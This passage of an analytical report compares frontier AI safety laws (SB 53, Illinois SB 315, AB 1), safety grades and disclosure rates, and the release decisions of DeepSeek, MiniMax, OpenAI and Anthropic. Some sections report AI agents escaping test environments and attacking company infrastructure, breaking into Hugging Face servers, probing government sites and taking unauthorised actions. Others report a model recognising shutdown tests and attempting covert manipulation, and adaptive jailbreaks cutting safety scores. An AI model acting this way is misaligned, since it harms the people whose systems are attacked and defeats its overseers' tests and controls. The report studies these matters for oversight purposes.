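*Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, gives the main reply. It describes an evidence dilemma in which governments that make detailed rules too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later rules will need, with public bodies checking what companies disclose.

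The answer depends heavily on how compliance is checked, which is where SB 53 is weakest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group whose work inspired the law, concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" (quoted by ARI), because tobacco companies had distorted public understanding even when evidence was available. The report called for independent verification, but the legislature passed the law without it.

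Singer and colleagues want California to build on SB 53 by strengthening its capacity to evaluate models, making sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. Some contributors to their report have since taken jobs with the organisations it concerns, including one at Anthropic and one at the state office that receives incident reports. This doesn't refute their argument, but it does mean that not all of its supporters are outside observers.

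The critics have the better case on the text of SB 53, because a vague framework is safer for a company than an exact one and nobody regularly checks either. The defenders can point out that within about a year of the law's passage, Illinois had passed a law requiring audits and Californian legislators had proposed something stricter, partly in response to incidents that had looked hypothetical in 2025.

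### Auditors and evaluators

Illinois's SB 315 will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. According to METR, the auditor must understand frontier model safety, have no financial interest in the developer, and receive a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to the material the auditor reasonably needs, but may insist on confidentiality and let the auditor read sensitive documents only on its premises.

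The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, and whether it published the required reports on its models. The audit report must explain any material deviations and recommend corrections. Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to make public a summary of it and a version with sensitive material removed, and to send that version to the state. Officials may ask to see the unredacted report.

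An audit of this kind would probably reveal that the imaginary developer had tested ten volunteers instead of eighty graduates. It would not assess whether eighty was enough, or whether a model that made graduates 1.9 times as successful should have been released without filters. This is why METR calls it a procedural audit. It makes false compliance claims riskier but does nothing about vague promises, and a careful company may make its commitments vaguer if it expects an audit.

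Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that, beyond Illinois, California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. California's latest proposal, AB 1, would put evaluators inside the companies. Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026, and it is not yet law.

| | SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | AB 1 as introduced |
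|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | None required | Yearly audit by a firm the developer hires | Evaluators assigned by the state to work inside large developers |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Test for a large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 24 hours |
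| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 hour |

AB 1 would also widen the definition of a critical incident to include the kind of loss of control seen in 2026. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks before using a frontier model internally as well as before releasing it. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. This would address ARI's complaint that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk even after finding one in a model already in use.

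Unlike Illinois's auditors, state-assigned evaluators would not be chosen by the company. They could also see problems as they arise instead of reading about them a year later. They would still need enough expertise to question the company's staff, and enough independence to keep doing so after months of working alongside them.

Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports AB 1 in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, and expects it to pass in similar form once its technical faults are fixed. Bonta and the California Department of Justice are co-sponsoring it, so the officials who enforce SB 53 are asking for stronger powers. Mowshowitz also describes a more aggressive bill, SB 27, which would limit how much computing power laboratories could use for AI research and might cap how fast capabilities grow. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed the bills, but they don't speak for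 their companies. Either bill could change a great deal before a final vote.

### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law, but it has not done so for frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

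Barmann reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive federal AI bill, but that it had not passed. None of the main frontier AI proposals before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws.

A later federal bill might copy SB 53. Companies have reason to prefer one national rule to several state rules with different deadlines, and SB 53 would be a convenient model because they already comply with it. ARI opposes using it as the model, partly because Congress updates laws so slowly. California can amend a definition within a year, but a federal copy could keep the 2025 definitions long after they stopped covering the most dangerous models. If the federal law also barred states from going further, it could cancel Illinois's audits before the first one took place and stop AB 1 from taking effect.

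## Do the frameworks change what companies test, disclose and release?

Companies with published frameworks generally test more and disclose more than companies without them, but it is hard to show that the frameworks are the reason. The clearest effect on a release came in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed development of Astra because the model might have reached the highest level of cyberattack ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic and MiniMax also held models back in 2026, apparently without a published rule requiring it.

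### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the 31 had such results by launch day. Another 13 models had some safety information but no results for the particular model, and the other 813 had no safety disclosure that SemiAnalysis could find.

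These figures measure disclosure, and companies may have tested many of the 813 models privately. Some private testing certainly happens. CAICT, the state think tank behind the industry pledges, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and works with the AI Industry Alliance to recruit companies for it, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. SemiAnalysis would count those tests only if someone published a result for a named model.

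The rate also depends on what counts as a release. A company might publish a full safety report on its best model and then release nine smaller versions without separate reports. If each version counts as a release, the company's rate is 10%, even though readers know a good deal about the most dangerous of the ten models. The period also begins two years before anyone had written a frontier safety framework, so a rate for 2026 alone would be better evidence of whether the pledges had any effect.

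Even so, nine results by launch day is very few. At least seven of the nine companies, counting ByteDance through its cloud business, signed the December 2024 commitments, which include a promise to disclose each model's abilities, limits and potential risks. The low rate suggests that this promise led to few published results. It doesn't prove that the companies broke the promise, since a company can describe a model's risks without giving a test result.

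SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, so its 3.6% figure can't show whether Chinese developers disclose less than American or European ones. A fair comparison would need the same count for companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral, with minor versions treated the same way. Legal obligations do differ, since SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model.

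### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gives a rougher comparison across countries. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged their grades. The table shows each company's overall grade and its grades in the three domains most relevant to frameworks.

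| Company | Full framework published by June 2026 | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | Yes | F | D- | D | D |
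| DeepSeek | No | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | F | F | F | D- |

The risk assessment grades are the most useful here because they cover tests companies have carried out on their current models, not tests they have promised. One indicator is whether a company runs controlled trials like the imaginary developer's experiment with biology graduates. All four companies without a full framework failed risk assessment, and all five with one got higher grades.

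We would expect that pattern if frameworks made companies test more, but also if the companies that already worried about severe risks were the ones that wrote frameworks. Nine companies are too few to tell from the grades which explanation is right. The four that failed are also all outside the United States, and the panel could grade only the tests it knew about, so an F may partly reflect tests that a company didn't disclose.

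xAI is the clearest case of a framework that doesn't do its job. The reviewers found that no procedure connected a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI's overall score was below those of Z.ai and Alibaba, which had no framework at all.

Mistral's case shows that the public may see little of the Code's effects. Mistral signed the whole Code and still came last in the Index, whose reviewers urged it to publish a full framework. It may not have broken any commitment, since the Code requires a framework only from companies with a systemic-risk model and lets those companies send the full text to the AI Office. The Institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before the Commission could enforce the rules.

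The Index gives graders the relevant passages of the Code, SB 53 and other state laws as context and lets them decide how much weight these deserve. It doesn't score compliance with the Code. For the previous edition, for example, the Future of Life Institute (2025) set the Code's rules on outside evaluators beside what eight companies had disclosed about external tests of models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1. Signing the Code is also an indicator under information sharing, as is signing the Seoul pledge, so a company can earn some credit for a signature before it has changed anything.

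That previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), concluded that companies' practices fell below the bar set by the Code and other emerging standards. This conclusion is an expert panel's opinion, based mostly on public information, and is much weaker evidence than an audit would be. The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true.

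The newer edition also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. The same companies were publishing fuller frameworks at the time, so a company can expand its framework and still weaken the most important promise in it.

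The Index grades frameworks using criteria from SaferAI, a nonprofit that keeps its own ranking of the published frameworks and updated it in July 2026. Neither the Index's grades nor SaferAI's ranking accounts for DeepSeek's December policy. That policy might raise DeepSeek's framework grade, but the panel would have to decide how to treat a document that the company removed within a day.

### Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813

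DeepSeek now has one detailed outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 26 November 2026. DeepSeek commissioned it for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings.

These are good terms for a paid evaluation, but Concordia helped write the Shanghai framework that DeepSeek's red lines draw on. Concordia also evaluates models for a living, so it may want DeepSeek to hire it again. Whether it would pass the Code's test of independence depends on how much of its income comes from DeepSeek.

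The tests covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with and without the filters that protect the hosted service. Concordia compared the model with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI. In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of both the best closed model and the best open-weight model.

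The main concerns were cyberattacks and biology. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and may make certain laboratory problems easier to solve. It showed little ability to copy or improve itself. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's, but it was more likely than the other models to try to persuade people on harmful topics.

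The safeguards did less well. When attackers adapted their prompts to get past the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but downloaded weights come without them. Concordia tested the model only by sending it prompts through an API, so its tests don't cover an attacker who downloads and retrains the model.

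The model could behave better or worse in real use than it did in the shutdown tests reported earlier. Concordia found that it often showed signs of recognising such tests as tests.

The evaluation also gives a real example of the weakness in ranking a model against its rivals. If DeepSeek's own tests gave the same ranking, the model would be at L1 in every area under the December policy and would need no red-line analysis. Yet Concordia's central conclusion is that having weaker dangerous abilities doesn't necessarily make a model less risky in use, especially when its weights are open.

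No published document required DeepSeek to commission this work. The 2024 commitments don't call for outside evaluators, and DeepSeek published its own policy a week after the evaluation, though it may already have been following that policy internally. The model's version number suggests it dates from 13 August. If DeepSeek released it around then, Concordia's findings came out about three months later, too late to inform people who had already downloaded it. The findings can still affect how DeepSeek handles its next model.

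### MiniMax restricts M4

MiniMax restricted its new flagship model, M4, when it began selling access on 3 December 2026. Restricting a model at launch is closer to what a frontier safety framework is for. MiniMax says M4 is at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source AI on most of the tasks it observed.

Ma (2026) describes the results of MiniMax's own tests of M4 in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article for the state-run newspaper Global Times. M4 broke modern encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken, and found many serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. It also combined flaws to escape from its test environment and attack MiniMax's infrastructure. The company then strengthened its systems.

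MiniMax reduced some of M4's cyberattack abilities in the public version. It will provide a separate edition with those abilities only to approved security research institutions, which Ma describes as domestic. According to TrustList's software directory entry *MiniMax M4* (2026), MiniMax will publish the weights only after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks.

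MiniMax still has no known framework, and it could have met the 2024 commitments by doing much less. It seems to have acted on what the tests revealed, including an attack on its own computers, which any company would have reason to respond to.

The delay may also cost MiniMax little, because until it publishes the weights, customers who want M4 have to buy access from MiniMax instead of running the model themselves or using a cheaper host. The weaker cyberattack abilities are better evidence of restraint, because they make the product less useful to some paying customers.

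Other Chinese companies tightened their releases at about the same time. Ma reports that Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent have disclosed new restrictions to curb misuse. Most of these companies have no published framework, so a shared cause is more likely than the frameworks themselves. It could be their models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks, the summer's incidents or quiet pressure from officials. Frameworks may have had an indirect effect, since OpenAI had restricted access to a model's cyberattack tools three months earlier and MiniMax could have followed its example.

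### OpenAI slows down Astra

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's published *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

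On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyberattack ability in Astra, an upcoming model. It had run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached this conclusion the night before. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

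Further tests confirmed the suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, and the company delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that by 1 September OpenAI was preparing a general release and planned to limit access to the strongest cyberattack tools.

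This is the best evidence so far that a framework can affect a release. OpenAI had set the threshold more than a year earlier. It publicly named the model that might have crossed it, and followed its rule before it was certain that the model had. However, the rule came from OpenAI's voluntary framework, not the separate document it wrote for California and the EU. The framework also let OpenAI judge for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and therefore how long the delay would last.

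OpenAI also took a broader step that month by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold after other work resumed. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI used the time to improve its monitoring, which is now meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

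OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern, the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. The attack alone might have been enough to prompt the pause, because a company whose agents have just broken into another company's servers has obvious reasons to stop and repair its test environment, whatever its framework contains. OpenAI paused training again after another incident, in which its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

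Liu reports that some online commentators doubted OpenAI's motives, suspecting that safety pauses could become a fashionable form of marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders have no good way to rule this out. OpenAI was also under pressure from investors at the time, because its revenue had grown by only 18% in a quarter while its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. A real delay would be expensive for a company in that position, but the company would also have more reason to disguise a disappointing result.

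### Anthropic pauses without a promise to pause

Anthropic's conduct helps to show what OpenAI might have done without its rule. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic had removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy five months earlier.

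The two companies had similar incidents in the same summer and paused for similar lengths of time, but a published threshold was part of the reason for only one of the pauses. This suggests that OpenAI would have paused some training even without one. The framework probably had a narrower effect. It specified which ability OpenAI's staff should test for, required extra safeguards for Astra, and gave the public a rule for checking the decision.

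On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). He said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company may extend the delay if Amodei is not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

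No published framework seems to have required the delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and describes them as first steps towards rules that Congress should adopt. Anthropic had not written the delay into its Responsible Scaling Policy, since the policy's web page still listed version 3.4, which took effect in July, as current on 2 December.

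The decision is surprising after the one in February, which an Anthropic executive defended by pointing to competitors "blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Nine months later, the company slowed down alone while its competitors kept working. Anthropic had kept its freedom to choose and still chose caution, but nobody could have relied on that choice in advance, and the company can reverse it without breaking a promise.

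It is also unclear whether the delay went against Anthropic's commercial interest. The company had been publicly traded for eleven days, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares jumped on the news. Amodei openly argues that responsible conduct helps a company attract staff and sometimes customers, and that rivals copy it for this reason. If so, companies will take some safety measures without a framework because those measures are good for business. The harder cases are delays that would lose customers and win no praise.

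In his essay, Amodei calls for a law to cover such cases. Ortutay reports that it would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This resembles the commitment Anthropic removed from its own policy in February, but it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.
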